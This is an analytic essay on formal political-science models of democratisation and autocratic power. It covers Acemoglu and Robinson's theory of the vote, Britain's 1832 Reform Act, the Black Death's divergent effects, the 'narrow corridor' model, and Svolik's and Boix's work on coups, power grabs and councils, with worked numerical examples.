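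Rain might also affect politics directly. Floods can block the roads protesters need, and drought sends young men from the villages to the cities, where it may be easier to organise them. Brückner and Ciccone point out that in countries with small farm sectors, rainfall had no significant effect on income or democracy. This is evidence against the flood explanation, but weaker evidence against the migration explanation, since drought presumably drives fewer people off the land where fewer people farm.

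Even taken at face value, the estimated effect implies that most windows go unused. If the effect is linear, a 5 per cent fall in income would raise the yearly chance of a transition from 3.6 to about 10 per cent, so roughly nine such years in ten would pass without one. This is consistent with the theory, because some autocrats can pay off or repress their opponents. But the figures would look the same if leaders facing the same conditions had simply made different choices. People may also turn against a government because they blame it for hard times, without considering how long their own power will last.

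The study also doesn't test the model's most distinctive prediction, that frequent windows for revolt keep an elite in power. It compares each country only with itself, so it can't measure the effect of fairly permanent features, such as how often droughts strike. A test would have to compare countries where crises are common with countries where they are rare, and these countries differ in many other ways.

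### Britain in 1832: the riots

Before 1832 at most 3 per cent of the English population could vote, and among the fast-growing industrial cities outside London only Liverpool had its own members of Parliament. The Reform Act of that year gave seats to such cities and enlarged the electorate to between 4 and 6 per cent of the population. Earl Grey, the prime minister who proposed it, said in 1831 that "the principle of my reform is, to prevent the necessity of revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson quote this remark, which fits their argument very well, although politicians also say such things to win over nervous colleagues.

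Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, looked for evidence that fear of revolution changed votes. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, English farm labourers burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money in the Swing riots. General elections took place just before and just after the main wave of riots, and the second was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies.

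Each additional nearby riot was associated with a 0.47 percentage point increase in the share of a constituency's seats won by reformers (the Whigs and a few Radicals), after controlling for earlier election results and local conditions. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no significant difference. The riots also did not predict the 1830 election results, which suggests that they did not simply break out where reformers were already gaining. Aidt and Franck also used walking time from Sevenoaks, near where the riots began, to isolate the part of the riots' spread that came from the road network, and found larger estimates.

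They conclude that the riots explain about half of the rise in the reformers' average share, from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. Their figures seem to imply nearer two-fifths, since they calculate that the riots alone would have raised the share to 48.1 per cent. Either estimate is good evidence that nearby disorder made some voters and patrons more willing to share power. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues report the same pattern in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

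But the labourers who rioted did not get the vote. In the basic model the elite gives power to the people who threaten it, whereas in 1832 it gave power mainly to owners and tenants of fairly valuable property. The 2006 book covers such cases by adding a middle class, which the elite can give the vote to so that the poor are left without allies. This addition fits 1832 quite well, but it also changes the theory, because the Act contained no credible promise to the labourers and, if it worked, did so by dividing the opposition.

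Members of Parliament responded differently from voters. In *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (2019), Aidt and Franck studied the House of Commons vote on the bill in March 1831. Violent unrest in towns had some influence, but unrest in the countryside did not. Peaceful agitation and mass support were important, and some members backed the bill because their counties stood to gain seats.

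### Britain in 1832: the decisions

The 1831 election was one of five points at which Aidt and Franck think reform could have failed. A government that favoured reform first had to take office, and one did in November 1830 after a long stretch of Tory rule. The bill then passed the Commons by 302 votes to 301. After the reformers won the election, the House of Lords rejected the bill. In May 1832 Grey offered his resignation, riots followed in the industrial towns, and the King gave up trying to form a Tory government under the Duke of Wellington. He then promised Grey enough new lords to pass the bill, and the Tory lords gave way.

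Thomas Ertman uses this kind of detail in his account, which rests on the decisions of a few leaders. As Capoccia describes it, Ertman sets those decisions among long-running conflicts over political corruption and the rights of religious minorities, but denies that pressure had built up steadily until change was unavoidable. Some of the choices made by Wellington and his fellow Tory Robert Peel are famous. In November 1830 Wellington told the Lords that the existing system needed no reform, and his government fell within about two weeks. In May 1832 Peel refused to join the ministry that Wellington was trying to form.

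The earlier bouts of hard times raised the demand for reform without producing any, which is hard to explain with the basic model. In the model, if extending the vote is the elite's best response to one recession, the elite would have extended it in the first. Weaker threats in the earlier periods could explain the difference, but that claim needs evidence other than the fact that the elite did not give in.

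The two accounts largely explain different things. Aidt and Franck explain why some constituencies changed sides once there was an election about reform, while Ertman explains why there was a reforming government, and so a bill to hold an election about. They conflict only over what would have happened otherwise, for example if Wellington had offered a small reform in November 1830 while the riots went on as before. His leverage over the outcome was low if a similar Act would have followed within a few years anyway, and high if the offer would have split the reformers and satisfied enough of them for a generation. We can't tell which is true from the map of the riots or the story of the negotiations.

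The single-vote majority in the Commons is just as ambiguous. Any one of the 302 members who voted for the bill could have defeated it that night by voting the other way, so each had a leverage of 1 over the vote. But Grey thought a majority of one was too small to get the bill through the Lords, and he asked the King for an election. He might well have done the same if he had lost by one, in which case no single member had much leverage over the Act.

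### Who are "the poor"?

The basic model treats the whole elite as one player, so it cannot represent a quarrel between Grey and Wellington. It also treats the poor as one player, which has drawn more criticism. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, objects that Acemoglu and Robinson leave out collective action problems and deduce what a group will do from what would be good for it.

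Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that their 2001 model simplifies the decision to join a revolution. Taking part costs an individual nothing extra and brings private rewards, so nobody has a reason to leave it to others. They defend this by citing research, dating back to Gordon Tullock's work in 1971, which found that revolutionary leaders concentrate on rewarding their followers individually. Their 2006 book gives participation a cost and considers how a movement could overcome it by indoctrinating its members, paying them, or sharing the gains only among those who took part. For example, the Viet Minh, the communist-led movement that fought the French in Vietnam, gave land to peasants who cooperated, although its leaders preferred collective farms.

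Sharing the gains only among participants solves part of the problem. Suppose the dictator's circle owns property worth a million days' wages, after subtracting what a revolution would destroy, and fifty thousand people fill the square and divide it. Each gets twenty days' wages, enough to attract anyone who would take the risk for less. But anyone who expects the square to be empty expects to get nothing for taking the risk. If everybody expects that, everybody stays at home, which is also an equilibrium. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge this second equilibrium in a footnote and presume that the group is "somehow able to solve the coordination problem", for example through its leaders.

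Acemoglu and Robinson also argue that because collective action is hard to start and harder to keep up, the poor will manage it in some periods and not in others, which is one reason their power is temporary. In the illustration above, q would then be the chance that the poor manage to act together in a given period. This makes rare windows more believable, but the modeller still has to supply q. The theory explains why a united crowd should demand institutions instead of money, but not whether the crowd will unite. That depends on what each person expects the others to do, which the model leaves out because it treats the poor as a single player.

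## Why do similar societies part ways after the same shock?

Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the vote follows one country at a time, but in *Why Nations Fail* (2012) they ask why similar countries can develop very differently after the same upheaval. They distinguish inclusive institutions, which spread power and economic opportunity widely, from extractive ones, which concentrate both in a small elite. They argue that small institutional differences between countries build up slowly and matter little until a major event upsets the balance of power. Those differences can then send the countries in opposite directions. Acemoglu and Robinson call this event the critical juncture, whereas Collier and Munck would call it the shock.

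### The Black Death in west and east

The plague reached the Black Sea port of Tana in 1346 and killed about half the people wherever it struck. Most European peasants were serfs, who owed their lords unpaid labour and could not leave without permission. With so many workers dead, the survivors could bargain. The last few tenants of Eynsham Abbey in England threatened to leave unless the abbot cut their fines and unpaid work, and he did. In 1351 the English government tried to force wages back to their old level and threatened to imprison workers who left their employers. The Peasants' Revolt broke out thirty years later, and the rebels captured most of London. They lost, but the government stopped trying to enforce the wage law, and labour services dwindled.

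Eastern landlords had the same reason to hold their workers down, and they succeeded. They took over more land and, once western Europe began buying eastern grain after 1500, demanded more and more unpaid work. In Mecklenburg, in eastern Germany, workers owed a few days a year in 1500, one day a week by 1550 and three days a week by 1600.

Acemoglu and Robinson trace this divergence to differences that looked minor in 1346. Eastern lords were a little better organised and held larger, more consolidated estates, while eastern towns were smaller and the peasants less organised. The explanation is plausible, but all of these differences favoured the lords, so together they may not have been small. The comparison also depends on the plague having killed a similar share of people in both regions, as Acemoglu and Robinson think it did. The sharpest changes in the east came some 150 years later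 with the grain trade, a second shock that may explain much of the divergence.

### Amplification and choice

Acemoglu and Robinson also write that the outcome of a juncture is "not historically predetermined but contingent". They say it depends on which side wins, which groups form effective coalitions and which leaders turn events to their advantage. This fits poorly with their account of the plague. If small differences in 1346 settled the result, the plague amplified existing structural differences, and someone with good enough records could have forecast what followed. There was room for choice only if the same lords and peasants could have reached either outcome.

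The plague case mostly supports amplification. England's rulers tried to do what the eastern lords did, but failed because English workers were strong enough to resist. Even the rebels' defeat in 1381 did not restore the old order, which suggests that the outcome of the fighting had little effect on the end of serfdom.

The book's main example of contingency is the Spanish Armada of 1588. Many people expected the Spanish fleet to beat the English, but it ran into bad weather under a commander who had taken over at the last minute and made serious mistakes. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that without this English victory, Atlantic trade would not have enriched the merchants who later helped to limit the power of the crown. If so, English history depended heavily on the events of that summer. But nobody could control the wind, so only the commander's decisions, and the decision to appoint him,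 are evidence of agency.

A simple equation shows how a small difference can have a large effect without any randomness. Let x measure how far a country's institutions favour workers (positive) or lords (negative), and suppose that after the plague

dx/dt = x − x³

The left-hand side is the rate at which x changes. A country at exactly 0 stays there, but any small departure grows until x reaches +1 or −1, where x and x³ cancel out. A country that starts at +0.05 reaches 0.35 after two units of time and 0.94 after four, then settles at +1. One that starts at −0.05 follows the mirror image of this path to −1. The gap between them always grows from 0.1 to 2.

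A forecaster could still get the result wrong. Suppose they estimate from historical records that a country started at +0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. With no other information, they should give it about a 16 per cent chance of ending at −1. All of this uncertainty is about where the country started, so better records would reduce it.

The equation leaves room for choice if somebody can move x. Suppose that before the plague small differences faded, following dx/dt = −x, and that a country would reach the plague at +0.05 if nobody intervened. Somebody can push x down by 0.1 once. The push will send the country to −1 if it is made within about 0.7 units of time before or after the plague begins. If it comes earlier, too much of its effect fades before the plague arrives. If it comes later, x has already risen above 0.1, so the push can't take it below zero. The actor's leverage is 1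 inside this window and 0 outside it. The window in Pierson's urn could only close, but this one also opens. It closes early, when the two countries are only a tenth as far apart as they will eventually be.

So amplification and choice are compatible, as long as someone can push hard enough to cancel the initial difference. Acemoglu and Robinson don't name any king, lord or rebel who could have done that in their account of the plague.

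They do allow that chance and individuals help create the initial differences. Societies settle their conflicts differently because of their particular histories, "the role of individuals, or just random factors", and the results accumulate much as random mutations do in two separated animal populations. They call this institutional drift. A local quarrel in 1300 might therefore have influenced whether a region's peasants were free in 1600, though nobody involved could have known it.

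### A contest between state and society

Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, turned the idea of diverging paths into a formal model. An elite controls the state and builds up its capacity, for example to collect taxes. The rest of society builds up its own capacity to organise. Both capacities run from 0 to 1 and wear away without new investment. In each period, the two sides fight over the country's whole income, and the elite wins if

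s ≥ x + σ

where s is the capacity of the state, x is now the capacity of society, and σ is a random number centred on zero.

Each side gains most from investing when the two are evenly matched. Suppose σ has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. An extra 0.01 of capacity then raises a side's chance of winning by about 1.3 percentage points if the sides are level, but by less than 0.2 points if they are 0.6 apart. Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that capacity is harder to build from a low base, so a side that falls far behind gives up.

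This leads to three possible long-run outcomes:

- **Inclusive state.** The two sides start roughly level, each invests to keep up with the other, and both reach full capacity.
- **Despotic state.** The elite starts well ahead and society's capacity falls to zero. With no rival left, the elite invests only enough to offset wear, and the state's capacity settles below its maximum.
- **Weak state.** Society starts well ahead and the state's capacity falls to zero.

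The starting points that lead to a given outcome form its basin of attraction. In their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, Acemoglu and Robinson call the three outcomes the Shackled, Despotic and Absent Leviathans. The corridor of the title is the Shackled Leviathan's basin.

In this model, chance decides who wins each fight but doesn't affect the long-run outcome. The winner takes that period's income, but neither side's capacity changes. Both sides invest according to their chances of winning, which depend only on the gap between their capacities, so the country would follow the same path even if the elite lost every fight for a century through bad luck.

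In this model, a shock moves a country to a new position, and its effect depends on where the country started. Acemoglu and Robinson's example is war, which gives rulers a reason to strengthen the state. They argue that the Habsburg threat pushed the Swiss cantons from the weak basin into the inclusive one. The Thirty Years War pushed Prussia from the inclusive basin into the despotic one, as its ruler overrode the assemblies that had controlled his taxes. Montenegro's long wars with the Ottomans were not enough to move it out of the weak basin, because its clans kept defeating attempts to create a central government.

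These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because Acemoglu and Robinson did not measure where the basins' boundaries lay. They write only that it is "plausible to believe" Prussia began in or near the inclusive basin. Their evidence that the inclusive state became stronger than the despotic one is also thin. They estimate that taxes came to about 10 per cent of national income in Switzerland in 1860, compared with 5 per cent in Prussia. But the Swiss records cover only the central government, which took 1.8 per cent. Acemoglu and Robinson infer the rest partly from what the cantons collected a century or more later.

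Forecasting with the model would require measuring both capacities in advance. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) used four AI models to score the power of state and society in twelve countries for each decade. For most countries, changes in the state-power scores had almost no correlation with changes in an expert index. The index covers only control of territory, which barely varies in established states, so the scores may be better than this suggests. But Songhori drew the edges of the corridor only as an illustration, so even perfect scores would not show how close a country was to crossing one.

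In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, small initial differences have permanent effects only if people discount the future heavily. They prove that if both sides care enough about the future, every country ends up with an inclusive state wherever it starts, presumably because a side that has fallen behind will then invest in catching up.

### When can a leader change what people expect?

A model with one player on each side can't explain how the members of a side come to act together. Acemoglu and Jackson (2015) address part of this problem in *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms*. One of their examples is Nelson Mandela, who wore the jersey of South Africa's rugby team when he presented it with the World Cup in 1995. The team had long been a symbol of apartheid. Acemoglu and Jackson interpret gestures like this as attempts to change what black and white South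 Africans expected of each other.

In their model, each person deals with one member of the previous generation and one of the next, and must either cooperate with both or refuse both. Let mutual cooperation be worth 1 to each person, refusing be worth 0, and cooperating with someone who refuses cost L. The same payoffs can describe a protest in which two people together win concessions but one alone gets punished. A person cooperates if

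(1 − λ)p + λf ≥ L / (1 + L)

Here p is the chance that the previous person cooperated, f is the chance that the next one will, and λ is the weight placed on the next one. People see only an unreliable sign of what the previous person did. But a few people are prominent, meaning all later generations see exactly what they did. Some people are committed to cooperating or refusing whatever happens.

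Suppose that λ is 1/2, that a tenth of people always cooperate and a tenth always refuse, and that the most encouraging sign is three times as likely to come from a cooperator as from a refuser. The last prominent person refused, and everyone with a choice has refused since. A new prominent person who sees the most encouraging sign will estimate p at 1/4. If she cooperates, everyone with a choice will follow, so f is 0.9. The left-hand side is then 0.575, and cooperating is worthwhile for her if L is below about 1.35. An ordinary person who saw the same sign could expect only the tenth who always cooperate to do so in the next generation, so cooperating would be worthwhile only if L were below about 0.2.

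If the most discouraging sign is also three times as likely to come from a refuser, Acemoglu and Jackson's formulas give the following results for the equilibrium with the most cooperation, their main focus.

| Cost of cooperating alone (L) | After a prominent person refuses | After a prominent person cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.82 | Everyone with a choice cooperates anyway | Cooperation lasts |
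| 0.82 to 1.35 | A later prominent person who sees an encouraging enough sign restores cooperation | Cooperation lasts |
| 1.35 to 4.7 | Everyone with a choice refuses, prominent or not | Cooperation lasts |
| Above 4.7 | Everyone with a choice refuses, prominent or not | Cooperation erodes or never begins |

Cooperation "lasts" here if it continues until another prominent person refuses to cooperate. In other cases it erodes, because each generation is further from the good example and so has more reason to interpret an ambiguous sign as a refusal.

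When L is between 1.35 and 4.7, history keeps any prominent person who weighs the payoffs from cooperating first, even though everyone with a choice would follow. Only someone committed to cooperating regardless can change the norm. That person's action has a leverage of 1 over what everyone with a choice does next, but nobody could predict it from the payoffs. In the model, such people appear at random, as recessions do in the theory of the vote.

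A leader's influence also depends on who sees the leader act. The next person is more willing to follow if she knows that later generations will also have seen the act, because she can then expect them to cooperate with her. VoxEU's *How cooperation evolves*, a summary of the research for general readers, applies this to amnesties, which can work only if people widely understand and believe them. Acemoglu and Jackson do not measure whether trust between black and white South Africans rose after the World Cup, so Mandela's gesture is only an illustration of their theory.

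### Is agency left in a black box?

According to Collier and Munck, scholars of gradual change complain that research on critical junctures underplays agency. A version of this complaint applies to *Why Nations Fail*, which says that leaders and coalitions matter but explains most divergences by earlier institutions, leaving agency to account for the rest. Seretse Khama, for example, led Botswana to independence and helped make it one of Africa's few economic successes. Acemoglu and Robinson credit both the institutions he inherited and Khama himself, whom they call "an extraordinary man". But their theory doesn't explain why he acted differently from most other leaders of new African states, or estimate what would have happened without him.

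In MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, Acemoglu describes the argument of *The Narrow Corridor* as "a view that emphasizes the role of agency by individuals and society". The book's narrative may support this description, but the formal model contains no individuals, and each side's investments follow from the starting point.

Robinson has since returned to colonialism in a chapter on long-term prosperity for Collier and Munck's 2022 volume on critical junctures, and in his Nobel lecture. In *Paths to the Periphery*, Robinson (2025) reports that two initial conditions, the diseases European colonists faced and the density of the indigenous population, account for only about 30 per cent of the variation in countries' economic institutions. The other 70 per cent includes measurement error and unmeasured conditions, so it can't all be credited to choice.

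Robinson looks for much of the remainder in power relations and what he calls the normative order. On power relations, a chief executive in Zimbabwe told him that the country's institutions stayed so bad because "there's plenty of money in this country for 300 people". The normative order means shared principles about how society ought to work. In rural Ghana, farmers risk losing land they leave fallow. That risk lowers harvests, but the same system of land rights ensures that nobody is landless. Removing a corrupt elite would not change such a system, because people value it and would have to agree on a replacement.

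Botswana's founders managed this kind of change by building the new state around the *kgotla*, an assembly in which people could criticise their chiefs. Robinson writes that making this work "took a great deal of agency", but he also points out that the *kgotla* already existed throughout the territory and resembled a parliament more than most African institutions did. His account therefore attributes some of what looked like free choice to existing structure.

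The best reply to the criticism is that a theory can show when a leader's action would matter without predicting who will lead. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, for example, the payoffs and the quality of people's information determine when a visible act would change a norm. *Non-Modernization* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) offers a looser version of the argument, in which political change depends on "cultural and political entrepreneurship", where people recombine familiar ideas to justify a new order. China and Taiwan, for instance, share a Confucian heritage, but China has used it to support authoritarian rule and Taiwan has used it to support democracy. This version is harder to test, because one can find an entrepreneur behind almost any change after it has happened.

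Acemoglu and Jackson also sketch a version of their model in which people can make a sacrifice to become prominent. Someone who expects a member of the next generation to lead then has a reason to hold back, so would-be leaders face a collective action problem of their own.

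## What does Svolik's work show about power, information and chance?

Most dictators have more to fear from their colleagues than from the public, but Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of the vote treats a ruling elite as one player that mainly fears the public. The political scientist Milan Svolik collected data on authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, which excludes those who died naturally, lost an election or handed over to an heir. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), he reports how 303 of them fell.

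| How the leader lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls any removal of a leader by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 is an example.

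The table counts the removal of leaders rather than the fall of regimes. The Communist Party kept ruling after Khrushchev fell, whereas an uprising may bring down a whole system, so crowds could matter more for lasting change than their fifth of the total suggests. Insiders may also act because a crowd has shown them that the leader is finished. Crowds need insiders too, as in Romania in December 1989. A rally of about 100,000 people turned against Nicolae Ceauşescu and protests spread across the country, but he fell only once the army refused to keep using force.

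### From first among equals to autocrat

Most dictators don't control enough soldiers, money and officials to govern alone. They depend on a ruling coalition, the people whose combined power with the dictator is enough to keep the regime in place. These allies expect a share of power in return, but no court can make the dictator keep the bargain, so if he cheats, they can only try to remove him.

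Svolik (2009) modelled this bargain in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*. The dictator can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense, and they can threaten a coup to deter him. But they see only imperfect signs of what he is doing. If he replaces the head of the secret police, for example, he may be preparing to arrest them, or the old head may have been incompetent. A coup might also fail, with terrible results for everyone who joined it. So the allies won't rebel at every suspicious sign, and the dictator can sometimes take more power without facing a coup.

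Each successful power grab leaves the dictator's allies weaker against the next. In a contested dictatorship, they can still credibly threaten to remove him, which limits what he takes. In an established dictatorship, he has gained too much power for that threat to be credible. The main example in Svolik's chapter *And Then There Was One!* is Stalin, who began as a fairly obscure member of the Soviet leadership and ended up controlling it. Established dictators seldom lose office to their inner circle. A stroke killed Stalin, a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, and a popular uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi.

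The move from contested to established rule can be rare, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a ruler needs five successful power grabs to become irremovable. Each grab alarms his allies with probability 0.5, they rebel whenever they are alarmed, and a rebellion succeeds with probability 0.6. He survives each grab with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 and all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so about 17 of every 100 such rulers would become irremovable.

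Nobody in this example behaves randomly. Every ruler pushes on because he thinks the prize is worth the risk, and every group of allies rebels if and only if it is alarmed. The hundred rulers are identical, though biographers of the 17 who succeeded would probably attribute their rise to personal qualities. Svolik expects personal autocracy to be a "rare but nevertheless systematic phenomenon", as it is in this example. A forecaster could predict roughly how many rulers would succeed but not which ones.

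The structural element in the example is the balance of power, which sets the 0.6 probability that a rebellion succeeds. If the allies were strong enough for nine rebellions in ten to succeed, the ruler's chance of surviving all five grabs would fall from 17 to 5 per cent. The ruler chooses how far to push. If he took ten smaller steps to reach the same position, and each alarmed the allies only a fifth of the time, his chance would be 28 per cent. If he left the bargain alone, he would never become an autocrat, so choosing small steps over none has a leverage of 0.28. Chance determines what signs the allies see and who wins if they fight.

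A constant 0.7 is too simple, because every grab changes the balance of power. Suppose a rebellion's chance of success falls from 0.6 at the first grab to 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and then 0.2. The ruler now has a 32 per cent chance of surviving all five grabs, rising to 77 per cent if he survives the first three. The allies' decision to rebel has a leverage of 0.6 over his removal at the first grab but only 0.2 at the last. They can stop him most easily at the start, when they have the least evidence that they need to.

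The balance of power can also determine who falls, without chance playing a part. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, describe a model by Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin in which some members of a ruling group can eliminate the others if their combined power is greater. Suppose four members have power of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The strongest falls, because the other three have 12 between them and will be safe from one another afterwards. If two of those three eliminated the third, the stronger of the pair would then eliminate the weaker, who can foresee this and won't agree to it.

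If the group also has a fifth member with power of 20, nobody is eliminated. The other four could eliminate him, since they have 22 between them, but the member with 10 knows that he would be next. Acemoglu and his co-authors liken the member with 10 to Lavrentii Beria, whom the rest of the Soviet leadership eliminated after Stalin's death, and Gehlbach and colleagues suggest thinking of the member with 20 as Stalin. On this account, Stalin's stroke was an accident, and the balance of power it left behind led to Beria's fall. The numbers are only illustrative, though, and with 13 instead of 10, Beria could have eliminated the other three himself.

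### A rebellion as a global game

The example of the five grabs treats the allies as one player, a simplification that Apolte criticised in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of revolt. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, by Boix and Svolik, instead models a ruler who governs with many allies, none of whom matters much alone. When a challenger appears, each ally has to choose between the ruler and the challenger without knowing what the other allies will do.

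The balance of power determines how many allies the challenger needs. Suppose a government must command 60 per cent of the power in the country and the ruler personally has 20 per cent, so he recruits allies with another 40. The challenger can draw on the 40 per cent that the ruler has left out. He needs 20 more, which is half of the ruler's allies. If κ is the power that a government needs and λ is the ruler's own share, the fraction of allies who must defect is

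ρ* = (2κ − 1) / (κ − λ)

An ally's payoff depends on her choice and on whether enough others defect.

| | Rebellion fails | Rebellion succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| She supports the ruler | b | 0 |
| She joins the challenger | θ − r | θ |

Here b is the ruler's reward for loyalty, r is the punishment for a failed rebellion and θ is what the challenger offers. (The challenger can still give his followers something if he fails, such as a high position in exile.)

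Suppose b and r are both 1. If everyone knew the challenger's offer exactly, nobody would join him for less than 0 and everybody would join for more than 2. Between those values, the outcome would depend on what the allies expect. With an offer of 1.2, an ally who expects the rebellion to succeed joins, because she gets 1.2 by joining and nothing by staying loyal. If she expects it to fail, she stays loyal, because she gets 1 by staying and 0.2 by joining. There are therefore two equilibria, as with the crowd in the square, and a forecaster cannot tell from the payoffs which to expect.

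Boix and Svolik solve this problem by modeling the rebellion as a global game, a model of coordination in which each player sees a slightly different noisy signal of the true situation. Plotters have to communicate in secret, so each ally hears about the offer privately and slightly inaccurately. She knows roughly what the offer is worth, but not exactly what the other allies have heard.

This small change leaves only one equilibrium. An ally whose signal is barely above 0 would benefit from joining only if the rebellion were almost certain to succeed, but she expects about half of the others to have lower signals than hers, many of them below 0, where joining is never worthwhile. So she stays loyal. An ally with a slightly higher signal can work this out and stays loyal too, and the same reasoning applies to successively higher signals. Similarly, allies with signals above 2 join whatever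 the others do, which leads allies with slightly lower signals to join, and so on downwards. The two lines of reasoning meet at a single cut-off, and each ally joins if her signal is above it.

To find the cut-off, consider an ally whose signal falls exactly on it, so that she is indifferent. The others will join if their signals are higher than hers. She has no idea how hers ranks, so she thinks every share of joiners from none to all is equally likely. To her, the chance that too few join is therefore exactly ρ*. Supporting the ruler is worth ρ*b to her on average, and joining the challenger is worth s* − ρ*r, where s* is her signal. Setting these equal gives

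s* = ρ*(b + r)

When half the allies must defect, the cut-off is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Suppose the signals are spread evenly within 0.05 of the true offer. If the offer is 0.97, a fifth of the allies receive a signal above 1 and join, and the rebellion fails. If it is 1.03, four-fifths join and it succeeds. Individual errors cancel out because there are so many allies. In Svolik's 2009 model, imperfect signals are one reason the outcome is uncertain, whereas here they remove the ambiguity about what the allies will do.

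The model can also produce rare windows. Suppose the challenger's offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2 and the noise is very small.

| Ruler's own share of power | Allies who must defect | Cut-off | Chance that a rebellion succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 0.80 | 60% |
| 20% | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 30% | 67% | 1.33 | 33% |
| 38% | 91% | 1.82 | 9% |

In the bottom row, only about one challenger in eleven (9 per cent) succeeds. But a forecaster who knew the offer would know the result in almost every case, so the low figure reflects ignorance about who will come forward and what they can promise.

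The model draws the offer at random, but in a real conspiracy somebody has to make it, which gives agency a role. When the cut-off is 1, raising the offer from 0.97 to 1.03 has a leverage of 1 over the ruler's fall, while raising it from 1.2 to 1.3 has none. An individual ally never has any leverage. The challenger may not know where the cut-off is, so he can have great leverage without knowing it.

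Boix and Svolik conclude that rebellions depend on political facts, such as the distribution of power, and not on whether the allies happen to settle on the same expectation. This seems too strong, because the single equilibrium depends on people getting much of their information privately. If all the allies watch the same broadcast and trust it far more than their own reports, both equilibria can return. The argument suits a palace plot better than a crowd that can see its own size, although Gehlbach and colleagues list several models that apply private signals to mass protest.

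### What a council changes

The allies also need to know whether the ruler is cheating them. In Boix and Svolik's model, joint rule produces benefits in good times and nothing in a crisis, and only the ruler sees which it is. In good times, he can falsely announce a crisis and keep all the benefits. Since the allies can't distinguish a lie from bad luck, they have to threaten rebellion whenever he doesn't share any benefits, so they will sometimes overthrow an honest ruler in a crisis.

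A council or legislature that regularly reviews the accounts removes this doubt. The allies can then forgive a real crisis and rebel only if the ruler has cheated. Honest rule becomes safer and therefore more valuable to the ruler, which gives him more to lose by cheating. Let m be the share of the benefits promised to the allies, π the chance of good times and φ the chance that a rebellion by unpaid allies succeeds. Let δ be the value now of a unit of benefits next period. Without a council, the ruler keeps his promise if

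δ ≥ m / (m + φ(π − m))

and with one he keeps it if

δ ≥ m / (m + φπ(1 − m))

Suppose m is 0.4, π is 0.6 and the ruler's δ is 0.8.

| Chance that a rebellion succeeds (φ) | δ needed without a council | δ needed with a council | What the ruler does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.60 | Shares power either way |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.74 | Shares power only if there is a council |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.85 | Cheats either way |

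The council matters only in the middle row. It lets the allies learn that the ruler has robbed them, but that doesn't help if they are too weak to act. The table holds payments to the allies fixed while their power falls. But a ruler who is strong from the beginning needs fewer allies and spends less on them, so he has less to gain by cheating. Boix and Svolik find that the overall effect of his initial power is ambiguous.

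The Soviet Politburo, the committee at the top of the Communist Party, fits the model well. Its formal rules hardly changed under Stalin. Its members mostly followed them before the Purges of 1936 to 1938, but afterwards Stalin decided who attended, when and where they met, and what they discussed. The meetings were often late at night and without minutes. When his health failed and he spent more time away from Moscow, the other leaders began to meet regularly without him, with fixed membership and agendas. They met 39 times in 1950, 38 in 1951 and 42 in 1952. The same people returned to rules once power was more evenly balanced among them. The Second World War had also given Stalin's associates more independence, but he attacked them as soon as it ended and restored his dominance. So the balance of power that constrained Stalin's choices was partly the result of those choices.

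Mexico is a less clear case. It had more than fifty presidents in the four decades after independence in 1821, about one every nine months. After the ruling party was founded in 1929, presidents came to replace one another peacefully every six years. Boix and Svolik also find that dictators with a party or a legislature last longer and survive economic downturns better than those without. Their theory predicts this, but we would also see it if dictators who were already secure found it easier to tolerate these institutions.

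### When any of them could resist

In Boix and Svolik's model of rebellion, an ally who stays loyal to a losing ruler gets nothing, so nobody gains by leaving the work to others. The allies only have to coordinate. When they resist a power grab, however, allies often do gain by leaving the work to others. If two ministers block the dictator's attempt to take over the army, all the other ministers are safer too, even those who kept quiet, so each would prefer that someone else speak up.

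This can make a large group of powerful people less likely to stop a power grab than a small one. Suppose any insider could block a grab by objecting. Blocking it is worth 1 to each insider, and objecting takes 0.2 from whoever objects. A lone insider would always object. If there are several and all behave alike, each is indifferent between objecting and staying silent only when the chance that nobody else objects is 0.2. With two insiders, each objects with probability 0.8 and the grab succeeds 4 per cent of the time. With ten, each objects with probability 0.16 and it succeeds 17 per cent of the time.

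Those probabilities can arise even if nobody acts at random. If insiders differ slightly in how much they would lose by objecting, and each knows only their own potential loss, each can be quite certain what to do while the others can only guess.

Recent statistical work on coup attempts since 1946 fits this argument. Army officers attempted fewer coups in dictatorships with strong ruling parties, and party officials attempted fewer where the army was strong. But the same pattern would appear if officers and officials distrusted each other and each group feared that the other would side with the leader. Either account could help explain why personal rule spread in countries whose elites once looked strong enough to prevent it. Vladimir Putin, for example, faced powerful oligarchs and security chiefs when he took office and gradually subdued them.

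### Democracies that have not fallen yet

Democracies pose a similar problem for a forecaster. Two may have the same record of thirty years' survival, one because nobody could overthrow it and the other because nothing has yet gone badly wrong.

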